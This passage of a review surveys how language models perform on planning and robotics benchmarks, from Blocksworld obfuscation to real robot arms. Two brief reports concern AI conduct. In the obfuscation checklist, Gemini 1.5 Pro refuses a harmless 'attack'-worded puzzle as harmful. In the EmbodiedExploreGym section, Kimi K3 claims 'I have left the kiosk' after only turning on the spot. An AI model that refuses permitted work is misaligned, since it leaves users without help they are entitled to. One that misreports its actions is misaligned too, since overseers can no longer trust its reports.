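A follow-up, *Look Further Ahead* (Aghzal, Plaku and Yao, 2024), tested GPT-4 Turbo on 25×25 grids with large obstacles or mazes. Success fell as the paths got longer, and the model rarely found the shortest one. In one case that needed two moves, one right and one up, it went three squares down and four up before turning right. Describing the obstacles in Python code worked better than listing them one by one, and drawing the grid with digits worked badly. Splitting a long path into sections of at most five moves also helped, but the researchers took the sections from the correct solution, so the model received points along the right route. They also limited each answer to 200 tokens, which left no room for long reasoning, so the results are little evidence of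 what a reasoning model could do.

GPT-4 had particular trouble with goals that no path could reach. In the 2023 test it never identified one, although most of the prompts included two examples of this. Such goals are rare on a grid with so few obstacles, so this result probably comes from a small number of problems, but o1-preview's trouble with impossible Blocksworld goals fits the same pattern. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on small open models' answers to 1,040 planning questions. Two separate abilities best explained the scores, judging single actions (such as whether the hand can pick up a block now) and judging what can be reached at all. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but had little effect on the second. A household robot needs both, since it should notice that a turkey won't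 fit in the microwave before taking it out of the fridge.

### What the puzzles and the household tests leave out

In a classical planning problem, the planner has every relevant fact and a complete list of actions with their effects. A household robot often doesn't know where an apple is, and it may drop the apple on the way. It also has to know things without being told, such as that a fridge makes food cold. A program can solve every Blocksworld problem without this knowledge, so a high score there is weak evidence of how well a model would do in a kitchen.

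A low score is also limited evidence, because obfuscation removes information that a household robot would have. People would give the robot instructions in ordinary words, rather than asking it to "feast" an apple from a "province". If GPT-4 knows from its training how people usually chill food, it can use that knowledge in most kitchens.

Household tests have the opposite weakness. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) argue that tests such as BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome involve fewer interactions between steps and often mix planning with reacting to what happens. In their 2023 study, they distinguish knowing which actions exist and what they do from putting those actions in an order in which they don't interfere with one another. The chilled apple task mostly tests the first, because a model that associates "chilled" with the fridge has most of the plan,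 and the sequence of opening the fridge, putting something in and closing it is common in ordinary writing. ALFRED has only seven types of task and has been public since 2019, so its solutions may also be in the training data.

A model can rely on recalled steps only when the setup is familiar. A one-armed robot holding an apple, for example, has to put it down before opening the fridge, a step that few recipes mention. GPT-4o's missing steps on BEHAVIOR could come from this kind of recall or from ordinary planning errors, so a tester has to vary the wording to tell the two apart.

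### Running an obfuscation check

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) describes a simple way to run this check. The study replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the action and relation names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model, solved 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% of the problems, respectively. The 95% confidence intervals for 0% and 100% replacement, 52% to 80% and 26% to 55%, overlap slightly, so 40 problems are barely enough to detect even a large drop.

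For household tasks, the check could go as follows:

1. Choose at least 100 tasks, and remove any whose goal already holds at the start. Debnath and colleagues found such cases among their generated problems.
2. Write down what each skill requires and what it changes. Household prompts often leave this out, and without it nothing tells the model that putting an apple in the "dax" makes it cold. Run the tasks in plain words with these rules included, and use that score as the baseline.
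3. Rename the skills, objects and relations everywhere, including in the solved examples, the list of valid actions and the error messages. A single "fridge" in an error message gives the game away.
4. Use about five vocabularies, some with unrelated words and some with random strings. Make them up for the test and don't publish them beforehand. Avoid violent words, since Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the "attack" version of Blocksworld on the grounds that doing so would be harmful.
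5. Translate each plan back and run it in the same simulator as the plain version. Count a step as a failure if it uses a name that wasn't in the prompt.
6. Allow plenty of reasoning, and count answers that run out of tokens separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more reasoning on obfuscated problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.
7. Read some of the reasoning, where it is available, to see whether the model has guessed what the words stand for.
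8. Add a version with a dictionary. If the score recovers, the model had trouble with the words. If it stays low, as GPT-4's did, the model can't combine translation with planning.

The two versions contain the same tasks, so the tester should compare them task by task. Suppose a model solves 12 of 100 tasks only in plain words and 2 only in the obfuscated version, and gets the same result on both versions of the other 86. If the wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

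A large drop means the plain score depends on familiar words, so the model may do much worse in a home with unusual equipment or rules. A tester can check this by keeping the ordinary words and changing one rule, for example so that the microwave opens only when the fridge is shut. A model that plans from the rules will change the order of its steps, while one that recalls the usual routine will probably leave the fridge open.

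## Adding camera images and low-level control

In the text tests, the model reads that there is an apple on the counter. A robot's camera supplies a picture of the counter instead, and the model has to find the apple in it. Some tests also replace ready-made skills with low-level control, so the model has to choose each step forward or each new position for the gripper.

### Planning from pictures in 2024

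In *MFE-ETP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V pictures of 100 household tasks from BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome, such as preserving the food left on a dinner table. The prompt stated the goal in general terms and listed the allowed actions, with what each one requires and changes. GPT-4V had to write the whole plan in advance. Researchers read the plans and accepted 19 of the 100 as reasonable and able to lead to the goal. MiniCPM, the best open model in the study, wrote no acceptable plan in 270 attempts.

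The 19% isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 40% on ALFRED, because the tasks were different and people, rather than a simulator, judged the plans. But Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4V separate questions about the pictures, and its answers suggest that visual perception was a large part of the problem. It identified the types of objects correctly 34.9% of the time and put pictures of a task in the right order 30.0% of the time, but it answered questions about how to handle an object correctly 71.2% of the time.

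For 50 of the tasks, the researchers then added to the prompt what GPT-4V should have been able to see, one kind of information at a time. They began with the objects ("the food on the table is an apple and a pie"), then added where things were and how far the task had progressed, and finally added knowledge about the task. All three kinds helped, and the gain was most noticeable when they added the information about space and time to the information about objects. Across the 100 tasks, correct answers to the spatial questions were the best predictor of a correct plan, although this is weak evidence because only 19 plans were correct. Zhang and colleagues recommend pairing such a model with an object detector and 3D data instead of relying on its own interpretation of the image.

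### EmbodiedBench: four environments, two levels of control

A year later, *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models in simulators, where a program could check the result. The first version tested 19 models, and the version published at the ICML conference tested 24. The 1,128 tasks come from four environments. Two let the model call skills, and the other two require small movements.

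| Environment | Tasks | What the model chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 300 | One of 171 to 298 skills, such as "find an apple" | Put washed lettuce in the refrigerator |
| EB-Habitat | 300 | One of 70 skills; the robot can go to furniture but not straight to an object | Find a toy airplane and move it to the right counter |
| EB-Navigation | 300 | Steps, turns and camera tilts | Go to the laptop |
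| EB-Manipulation | 228 | Positions and angles for the gripper of a robot arm | Put the star into the silver container |

EB-ALFRED uses LoTa-Bench's simulator with several repairs. Yang and colleagues corrected faulty instructions and added back the tasks involving two objects of the same kind.

To control the arm, the model returns seven whole numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its angles and one for open or closed. The simulator computes the path to that position. The harness also draws numbered boxes around the objects in the image and lists their 3D coordinates. So even in the hardest of the four environments, the model gets help with both perception and movement.

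All models used the same harness, which supplied the instruction, the current image, solved examples, the actions so far and feedback on whether each action was valid. The model described the image, reflected on its earlier actions and wrote a plan of any length. If an action failed, the model planned again from the current state. Household runs ended after 30 steps, navigation after 20 and arm control after 15.

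| Model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 68.0% | 44.7% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3% | 56.3% | 24.3% | 21.1% |
| InternVL 2.5 78B (MPO), an open model | 40.0% | 52.3% | 47.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0% | 32.7% | 32.8% | 4.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on the household tasks, and its lead over GPT-4o across all 600 is too large to be chance. GPT-4o led on navigation by a clear margin. It also led on arm control, but by only 3.5 points on 228 tasks, which could easily be chance. The "only 28.9% on average" reported for GPT-4o in the abstract is its average over the groups of arm-control tasks, not its score on the whole benchmark.

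GPT-4o's 56.3% on EB-ALFRED doesn't measure progress since GPT-4's result in LoTa-Bench either, because GPT-4 had to plan without feedback.

Yang and colleagues sorted the tasks into groups, such as basic tasks, tasks that name objects indirectly ("a receptacle that can keep food fresh for several days") and long tasks, which were generally the hardest. On EB-Habitat, Claude fell from 96% on basic tasks to 58% on long ones, and GPT-4o fell from 86% to 64%. In navigation, "long" means that the target is out of view at the start. Gemini 1.5 Flash found the target in 5% of long tasks and 56.7% of basic ones, while GPT-4o scored 55% on both.

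### What GPT-4o lost when the researchers took something away

Yang and colleagues removed parts of the harness one at a time to see which ones affected the scores. They removed images on all tasks, and the other parts only on the basic tasks of one environment.

| Removed | Tested on | GPT-4o with it | GPT-4o without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | EB-ALFRED, all 300 tasks | 56.3% | 58.0% |
| Images | EB-Habitat, all 300 tasks | 59.0% | 56.0% |
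| Images | EB-Navigation, all 300 tasks | 57.7% | 17.4% |
| Images | EB-Manipulation, all 228 tasks | 28.9% | 16.2% |
| Feedback on actions | EB-ALFRED, 50 basic tasks | 64% | About 54% |
| All solved examples | EB-ALFRED, 50 basic tasks | 64% | About 40% |
| Boxes around objects | EB-Manipulation, 48 basic tasks | 39.6% | 27.1% |

On household tasks, GPT-4o did as well without images as with them. GPT-4o mini did better without them, scoring 31.3% on EB-ALFRED compared with 24.0% with images. Removing the feedback or the solved examples hurt GPT-4o more than removing the images. Without feedback it completed only five fewer tasks, which could be chance, but without examples it completed about twelve fewer.

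In navigation, by contrast, GPT-4o's score fell by 40 points without images, and it completed none of the tasks in which the target started out of view. Its score on arm control fell less, probably because the object coordinates give a model much of the information in the image.

Adding images from the two previous steps confused the models about the current state of the arm. Medium resolution (500 by 500 pixels) worked better on the arm tasks than either lower or higher resolution. Adding pictures to the solved examples raised Claude's score on the basic arm tasks by 16.7 points, or eight tasks.

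### What it means to pass a vision benchmark blind

GPT-4o could complete more than half of the EB-ALFRED tasks without camera images because the text contained most of what it needed. The list of skills names the objects, the skill "find an apple" takes the robot straight to one, and the feedback includes the reason an action failed.

Even the EB-ALFRED tasks that describe objects by their appearance, such as "Put a knife in a blue container onto the black table in the corner", did not require images. GPT-4o completed 46% of these tasks with images and 52% without. If a kitchen has only one container that a knife fits into, a model can complete the task without seeing that the container is blue.

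On EB-Habitat's 50 long tasks, GPT-4o completed 64% with images and 36% without, a gap too large to be chance. The robot in EB-Habitat can only go to furniture, so it has to look at what is on each counter, and a task with several objects needs several such searches. GPT-4o's average across all of EB-Habitat fell by only three points without images, because the long tasks are a sixth of the total and it did slightly better without them on three of the other five groups of tasks.

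A score on EB-ALFRED is therefore evidence about planning with text feedback, and very weak evidence about vision. A vision-language model that beats another there may just be better at reading the list of skills.

A model may score the same with and without images because the images add nothing to the text, or because they hold useful information that the model can't extract. To tell these apart, a tester can add a third run in which the prompt describes the images in words, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4V. If the score rises, the images held useful information that the model had missed. Testing without images takes little extra work, so anyone who reports a score for planning from images should also report the score without them, separately for each kind of task.

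### Why GPT-4o failed

Yang and colleagues read 110 of GPT-4o's failed runs, ten from each group of tasks in EB-ALFRED and EB-Manipulation, and sorted them by the stage at which each went wrong.

| Type of error | EB-ALFRED | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (wrong, missing or impossible actions) | 55% | 44% |
| Reasoning (such as overlooking an earlier mistake) | 41% | 23% |
| Perception (misreading the image) | 4% | 33% |

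Only 4% of the household failures came from misreading an image, which fits the blind runs. Missing steps accounted for 23% of these failures and invalid actions for 22%. In another 17%, GPT-4o failed to detect a mistake in its earlier actions, and in 13% it stopped because it wrongly treated the task as complete. Models also make most of these errors on text tests.

With the arm, the planning errors were mainly inaccurate gripper positions. In 22% of the failures, GPT-4o misidentified an object despite the numbered box around it. It also chose most of its arm movements without a new image showing the results of earlier ones, since on average it wrote about 13 movements per task in fewer than three plans.

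### The same kitchen with less help

The models in EmbodiedBench date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones do much better when the harness tells them where everything is, but a test from July 2026 shows how much of that depends on the help. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *UniETP*, connected AI2-THOR, VirtualHome, Habitat and BEHAVIOR to one interface, so a model sees the same kind of input and calls the same actions in all four. They wrote 536 tasks and defined three levels of help:

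| | Full help | Partial help | Little help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in advance | Rooms, furniture and movable objects | Rooms and furniture | Rooms |
| Boxes around visible objects | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the model names an object | By its ID | By its ID | By drawing a box in the image |
| Combined skills, such as "heat the potato with the microwave" | Yes | No | No |

With full help, the best model was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robots, which completed 76% of the tasks. With partial help the best was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 35%. Xu and colleagues ran the third level only on the simplest tasks, such as opening one object, and with only three models:

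| Model | All tasks, full help | All tasks, partial help | Simplest tasks, full help | Simplest tasks, partial help | Simplest tasks, little help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 35% | 98% | 55% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 33% | 98% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 27% | 90% | 45% | 26% |

Claude Opus 4.7 completed nearly all of the simplest tasks when it had a full list of objects, but about a quarter of them when it had to search the rooms and point at things itself. The middle level removes both the locations of small objects and the combined skills, so the scores don't show how much each one helped. The results by simulator suggest that searching matters a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 79% to 15% in BEHAVIOR, where the homes are large, but only from 82% to 64% in VirtualHome, which has fewer objects to handle.

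With full help, the hardest tasks were those that require one particular object, such as the dirty cup rather than any cup. No model completed more than 50% of them. Xu and colleagues observed that the models mostly chose objects by category and overlooked differences within a category. EB-ALFRED and most older household tests seldom expose this weakness, because they usually accept any object of the right category.

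The models also had trouble seeing whether an action had worked. With full help, Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, completed 66% of tasks when the harness reported whether each action had succeeded, and 48% when the model had to judge from the images. Reporting the reason for a failure as well did not raise the completion rate further.

### Remembering what the camera showed

A camera shows one view at a time, so a robot that searches a building has to remember what it saw in other rooms. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) tests this with 307 tasks in 11 simulated places, including a hospital, a supermarket and a village. The agent sees through a first-person camera and talks to scripted characters. In one type of task, it has to find out what to inspect, inspect it, and report the details to the right person. Tools take care of the walking, and the agent has up to 100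 rounds of decisions. The tasks involve almost no handling of objects, so they test searching, remembering and planning, but not chores.

| Model | All 307 tasks | Finding people or things by sight | Following routes | Collecting and passing on information | Conditional or changing instructions | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.4% | 59.4% | 56.5% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 63.5% |
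| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.5% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 68.1% | 79.6% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.2% | 59.4% | 52.2% | 71.4% | 79.6% | 40.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.3% | 45.3% | 50.0% | 72.5% | 79.6% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14.0% | 23.4% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

The four strongest of the 12 models all scored the same on tasks with conditional or changing instructions. They differed most on the 52 memory tasks, in which the agent must inspect several objects and record which features belong to which place, or return to an earlier spot after doing something else. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 40% of these tasks and Gemini 4 Argon completed 63%.

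The researchers also gave two models a complete map at the start, which removes much of the need to explore and remember. GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 52.8% to 73.0%, and it needed 35 rounds per task instead of 54. Sharper images brought no consistent improvement, so GPT-6 Sol's main problem was not knowing where things were.

The researchers had GPT-6 Astra review Gemini 4 Argon's 100 failures. It attributed 63% of them to an early error that Gemini never corrected, such as not getting information that a later step needed. Another 15% came from faults in the environment or the tools, so even a perfect agent might not reach 100%. Another model, Kimi K3, failed a task in which it stood inside a kiosk and had to deliver a message to a man outside. It turned 90 degrees on the spot and wrote "I have left the kiosk". It later gave the message to the clerk inside and ran out of rounds.

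The 67% is a success rate on tasks chosen to be hard, not a general success rate. Ji and colleagues started with 839 candidate tasks and kept only those that their review found hard enough. A GPT-6 Astra agent drafted the tasks from scenes that people had annotated, and GPT-6 Astra was also one of the models tested. Nothing in the results suggests that it benefited, but the comparison would be cleaner if none of the tested models had helped write the tasks.

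### Questions about pictures, with nothing to carry out

*Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) does not use a simulator. It has 699 questions about images, and another language model grades the answers. The grader's verdicts matched people's in every case in a sample of 200. The questions cover spatial understanding, changes over time and multi-step planning. In one type, the model being tested is given a starting arrangement of objects and a target arrangement, and must produce the moves that turn one into the other.

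Qwen3.8-Max scored highest of the 28 models, at 75.0%, followed by Kimi K3 at 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 65.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.4%, although it led UniETP's middle level. Answering questions about still images and searching a house are different skills, and a model's rank on one does little to predict its rank on the other.

The overall scores also hide large gaps between tasks. Qwen3.8-Max scored 81.7% on planning but only 38.0% on counting objects across several images without counting the same one twice. Kimi K3 scored 10.0% on the rearrangement questions, which resemble Blocksworld problems shown as pictures. Qwen3.8-Max also mistook mirror reflections for real objects, which could send a robot toward a wall.

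Extra camera views can lower accuracy. On questions about where objects are relative to each other, Qwen3.8-27B got 90.9% right with one useful view and 68.2% when four misleading views were added. The much smaller Qwen3.5-2B fell from 93.2% to 22.7%. Letting models reason before answering helped most with planning, raising scores by an average of 31 points across ten models, compared with 15 points for spatial understanding. This suggests that longer reasoning can correct planning mistakes more easily than mistakes in understanding the scene.

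These scores measure whether a model can describe a correct plan. Because the plan is never carried out, the test can't measure whether the model would notice a failed step.

### How far the gap between planning and movement has closed

In 2025, GPT-4o completed more than half of the household tasks in EmbodiedBench and less than a third of the arm tasks. Systems built on GPT-4o did much worse on jobs that combine searching, driving and grasping. *Look Before You Move* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results for two such systems, which had to find an object in a simulated home and carry it to another place. They chose a picture showing the right object in 57% to 59% of the tasks, but picked up the object in only about 1% and completed 0.33%. In this simulator an object sticks to the gripper once the gripper is close enough, so the systems mostly failed to get the robot to the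 right spot. An open model with 8 billion parameters that Qiu and colleagues trained on such tasks completed 71.76%.

General models have since improved a great deal at moving around. In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), 14 models followed written route directions through simulated buildings with only basic tools for looking and moving. Each model attempted 100 routes, and success rates ranged from 38% to 83%. The tasks differ from EB-Navigation's, so these figures don't measure the improvement over GPT-4o exactly.

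The clearest evidence of progress with robot arms and hands comes from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which covers 12 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 81.9% on RoboDojo, a set of tabletop tasks, and 87.3% on DexJoCo, which uses robot hands with fingers. GPT-4o would have failed at tasks like these. But before the test, GPT-6 Astra studied demonstrations of each task and wrote itself notes and helper programs, and it was allowed up to ten times the official number of steps. Within the official limit, its RoboDojo score was about a third as high.

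On some tasks, the demonstrations matter less than the extra steps. On four humanoid robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 70.8% of the time without demonstrations and 90.8% with them, both within the official limit. The benefit shrank when the test tasks differed from the demonstrated ones. The model also controlled robots better by giving gripper positions than by setting joint angles, so it still benefits from a controller that converts one into the other.

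Results were lower in the comparison by Huang, Zhao and colleagues, where GPT-6 Astra completed 76 of 182 manipulation runs. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) compares four general models on several abilities with one shared harness. All four scored higher on following instructions and spatial reasoning than on handling objects. So the gap between planning and movement has narrowed since GPT-4o, but it remains.

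Movement is no longer the only thing limiting these models. Across the 12 benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored lowest on long household activities and long navigation tasks, where it has to keep track of many subgoals. *SCOPER* (2026) tests how well a model observes, judges and recovers during a task. GPT-6 Astra completed 42.1% of its tasks, while people using the same interface completed 95.4%.

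## Testing plans on robots

GPT-4o completed 28.9% of EmbodiedBench's arm tasks, but the arm was simulated. On a real table, a block can slip out of the gripper or lie a centimeter from where the camera locates it. A language model seldom has to handle these problems alone, because most robot systems include motor skills that engineers programmed or trained separately. How well a robot's success rate measures planning therefore depends on whether the model or the engineers supplied the movements.

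### Weighing blocks with GPT-4

In *Interactive Planning Using Large Language Models for Partially Observable Robotics Tasks*, Sun, Hori and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 tasks that it couldn't plan from the starting information. In one, a robot arm has to stack the lighter of two blocks on the heavier. The blocks are the same size, so the robot has to lift both and compare the force sensor readings. In another, one block is stuck to the table and the robot has to find the one that moves.

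Planning researchers call such problems partially observable. The textbook method keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and updates it after every action:

new belief in s′ = C × P(observation | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, action) × old belief in s

The sum runs over all earlier states s, and C makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that block A is the stuck one. It tries to lift A, and A doesn't move. If a stuck block never moves and the grip slips in 10% of attempts to lift a loose one, the probability that A is stuck rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91.

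This calculation becomes impractical when there are many possible states, so Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 keep track in words instead. In each round, GPT-4 first acted as an evaluator, reading the history of actions and sensor readings and writing down what the robot had learned, what was still missing and whether an action had failed. It then acted as a planner, using these notes to write the next skills.

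The researchers supplied four skills: pick up a named block, place it at a position, reach a position, and reset the arm. GPT-4 had to work out the target positions and angles. It did not have to interpret images, because the robot located the real blocks by their printed markers. The researchers ran each task ten times in simulation and five times on a real arm.

| System | Two tasks with nothing to find out | Four tasks with something to find out |
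|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as planner and evaluator, simulation | 20 of 20 | 33 of 40 |
| GPT-4 as planner only, simulation | 20 of 20 | 23 of 40 |
| GPT-3.5 as planner and evaluator, simulation | 12 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on examples from GPT-4, simulation | 20 of 20 | 21 of 40 |
| GPT-4 as planner and evaluator, real arm | 10 of 10 | 18 of 20 |

GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5 here. GPT-3.5 could name the missing information but never produced a plan to collect and use it. Without the evaluator, GPT-4 sometimes repeated a measurement it had already made. The researchers checked every run by hand, because a robot that never weighs the blocks still has an even chance of stacking them correctly.

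The real arm succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 98%. Sun and colleagues attribute its advantage over the simulation (53 of 60) to a more accurate position controller and cleaner force readings, but a gap this small could also be due to chance. Most of GPT-4's remaining failures were reasoning errors, such as comparing the force readings along the wrong axis. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 could plan a short search for information, but weak evidence about control, since the blocks were easy to grip and the robot knew where they were.

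### LIMP: a formula between the instruction and the robot

Some instructions restrict how a robot gets to the goal as well as naming the goal. With LIMP, Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, addressed these by using GPT-4 as a translator and leaving the rest of the planning to conventional software. In their main example, a robot has to take a green plush toy to a nearby whiteboard and keep clear of another robot that stands in front of the toy. LIMP handles it in five steps:

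1. The robot has already moved around the building and made a 3D map from its camera images. The map has shapes but no labels.
2. GPT-4 translates the instruction into a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and in what order.
3. A person can check the objects and subgoals in the formula, which a program turns back into English, and ask for corrections.
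4. An image model finds the objects in the robot's pictures. A program then keeps those in the right place, such as the whiteboard in front of the toy.
5. A conventional planner turns the formula into a sequence of stages and computes a route for each.

The formula for the plush toy is:

F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ ¬D ∧ F E)))

F means "at some point from now on", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A stands for being near the toy, B for picking it up, C for being near the whiteboard, D for being near the other robot, and E for releasing the toy at the whiteboard. Each F is nested inside the previous one, which fixes the order of the steps.

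A plan that LIMP builds from this formula is correct by construction, meaning that it has to satisfy the formula. This guarantee doesn't cover GPT-4's translation of the instruction into the formula. Read strictly, the formula only requires the robot to be away from the other robot when it reaches the whiteboard, but a person would probably want it to keep its distance all the way. LIMP's route planner is stricter than the formula because it treats areas the robot should avoid as obstacles.

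Quartey and colleagues tested 150 instructions in five real environments. They compared LIMP with a planner that chooses skills, based on SayCan, and one that writes programs, based on *Code as Policies*. All three used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the same type of solved examples and the same movement software, so the study compares forms of output rather than models.

| Type of instruction | Number | LIMP | Choosing skills | Writing programs |
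|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed descriptions of objects | 24 | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Complex wording | 25 | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Simple, fixed phrasing | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex order of steps | 37 | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Complex order and spatial conditions | 39 | 79% | 38% | 38% |

LIMP produced correct plans for about 118 of the 150 instructions, compared with 95 for choosing skills and 82 for writing programs. Its advantage comes from the last two rows. GPT-4 could order subgoals in any format, but it often broke conditions such as "avoid" when it wrote the plan itself. Choosing skills did better on complex wording, by 24 instructions to 19.

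These percentages count plans that satisfy every condition in the instruction, not completed robot runs. The runs on a real robot are video demonstrations. A grasping program from the robot's manufacturer, Boston Dynamics, picks up the objects, and a simple routine lowers the arm to release them. LIMP's results therefore provide evidence about how well it turns language into goals, but almost none about how well it controls a robot. The system also assumes that nothing has changed since the robot made its map, so if somebody moved the toy, the robot would go to the old spot.

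SayPlan, another system from 2023, also gives a language model a map to plan with. According to Quartey and colleagues, it uses a 3D scene graph, which records a building's contents in layers, so that the planner can handle large environments.

### Butter-Bench and Project Fetch

In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs, had several chat models control a robot vacuum and asked them to "pass the butter". Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% on this test, called Butter-Bench, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 37%, according to AllMind's *AI Robotics*, a news summary. People averaged 95%.

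A robot vacuum has no arm and can drive to a point on its own, so control was a small part of the problem. The models had the most trouble with multi-stage route planning and social cues. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which was trained for robots, scored below both general models. Butter-Bench is evidence that chat models in 2025 planned much worse than people when directing a real robot, even where movement was easy.

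Anthropic's Project Fetch, from the same year, tested how much a chat model helps people program a robot. Two teams of four employees, none of them robotics experts, had to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half the time. With only one team in each condition, these gaps could easily come from differences between the team members.

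Project Fetch tested programming more than planning, because people made the decisions, Claude wrote most of the Claude team's program, and the robot dog's own software moved its legs. It also produced an example of a command that runs correctly but is still wrong. The Claude team told the dog to walk forward at one meter per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five meters away. An organizer caught the dog and switched it off before it hit anyone.

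In a second phase, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt tasks three times each. The steps it finished took about the same time in each run, so it was fairly consistent on the tasks it could do, but it still couldn't do others.

### Real robot arms in autumn 2026

By 2026 researchers were varying how much control they left to the model. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several models a range of bodies, including a robot arm and the dog from Project Fetch, with commands that ranged from direct motor control to more abstract instructions.

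GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, made direct control of robot arms look practical. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 机器之心, reports that in 20 attempts at each task, Astra put a red block in a bowl 19 times but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice. Both tasks need almost the same plan: pick up the object, carry it to the target and let go. They differ in precision and contact, so the gap in success reflects control. Astra chose positions for the gripper, and conventional software converted these into joint angles. When Astra had to control a walking four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands per second, it was too slow and lasted only five seconds.

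XDOF, a robotics company, runs a larger test on real two-armed robots. Its benchmark, Ember-0, has 16 tasks with 30 attempts each, and people label the grasping errors and collisions. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), another Chinese report, published by 量子位, reports that GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 19.6% and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. With 480 attempts, the gain is far too large to be chance. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts, and tied a knot in a rope.

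The Ember-0 tasks test both planning and control. Folding cloth is mostly a control problem, but in another task, a plush toy sits out of reach on a towel, and the robot has to work out that it can pull the towel. The average doesn't show which ability improved more.

Ready-made skills don't always help. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared two ways of using GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. When Astra chose among ready-made motions from text descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on a simple test. When it steered the arms from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test that required selecting the right object, compared with 30% for conventional control software. The likely reason is that the text left out something the images showed, and good motions are of little use without that information. Steering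 from images cost about $5 per run, and Toropov had to adjust the set-up for the model's slow responses.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares general language models with programs designed specifically for robot control across benchmarks. By November 2026, general language models held the first two places in its ranking. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system succeeded at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. Playground concludes that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

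### Practice first, then the test

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, released two robot tests that autumn. In AA-Robotics, from October, language models control physical robot arms in the company's laboratory. In AA-Robotics-Sim, from November, they control a simulated humanoid by writing and running code (Artificial Analysis, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). The humanoid is based on the Unitree G1 and has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

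Each of the ten tasks has a practice stage and a test stage:

1. The model gets five practice runs, one after another, each in a new scene. It can experiment and write notes, code and reusable skills.
2. The harness deletes everything except the files that the model wrote.
3. The model then attempts ten test scenes, with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details. Each attempt starts fresh from a copy of the practice files, so nothing from one test scene carries over to the next.

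Researchers supplied the in-context examples in older household tests. In this protocol the model has to produce its own, so the score partly measures whether it can learn from five attempts and write down what it learned. Testing in new scenes keeps it from replaying a movement that worked during practice. Scores from this protocol aren't comparable with scores from tests without practice.

A successful run earns 100 points, and partial progress earns fewer. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 and succeeded in 61 of its 100 test runs. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, with 43 successes, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7, with 41. Astra's lead is probably real, but the other two models are too close to rank by number of successes.

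The results differ far more between tasks than between these models. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation run without moving a package on the way, and most played the whole melody on a toy piano in most runs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on the piano, on an abacus and on fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brings. These three tasks and navigation account for 40 of its 61 successes. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 runs.

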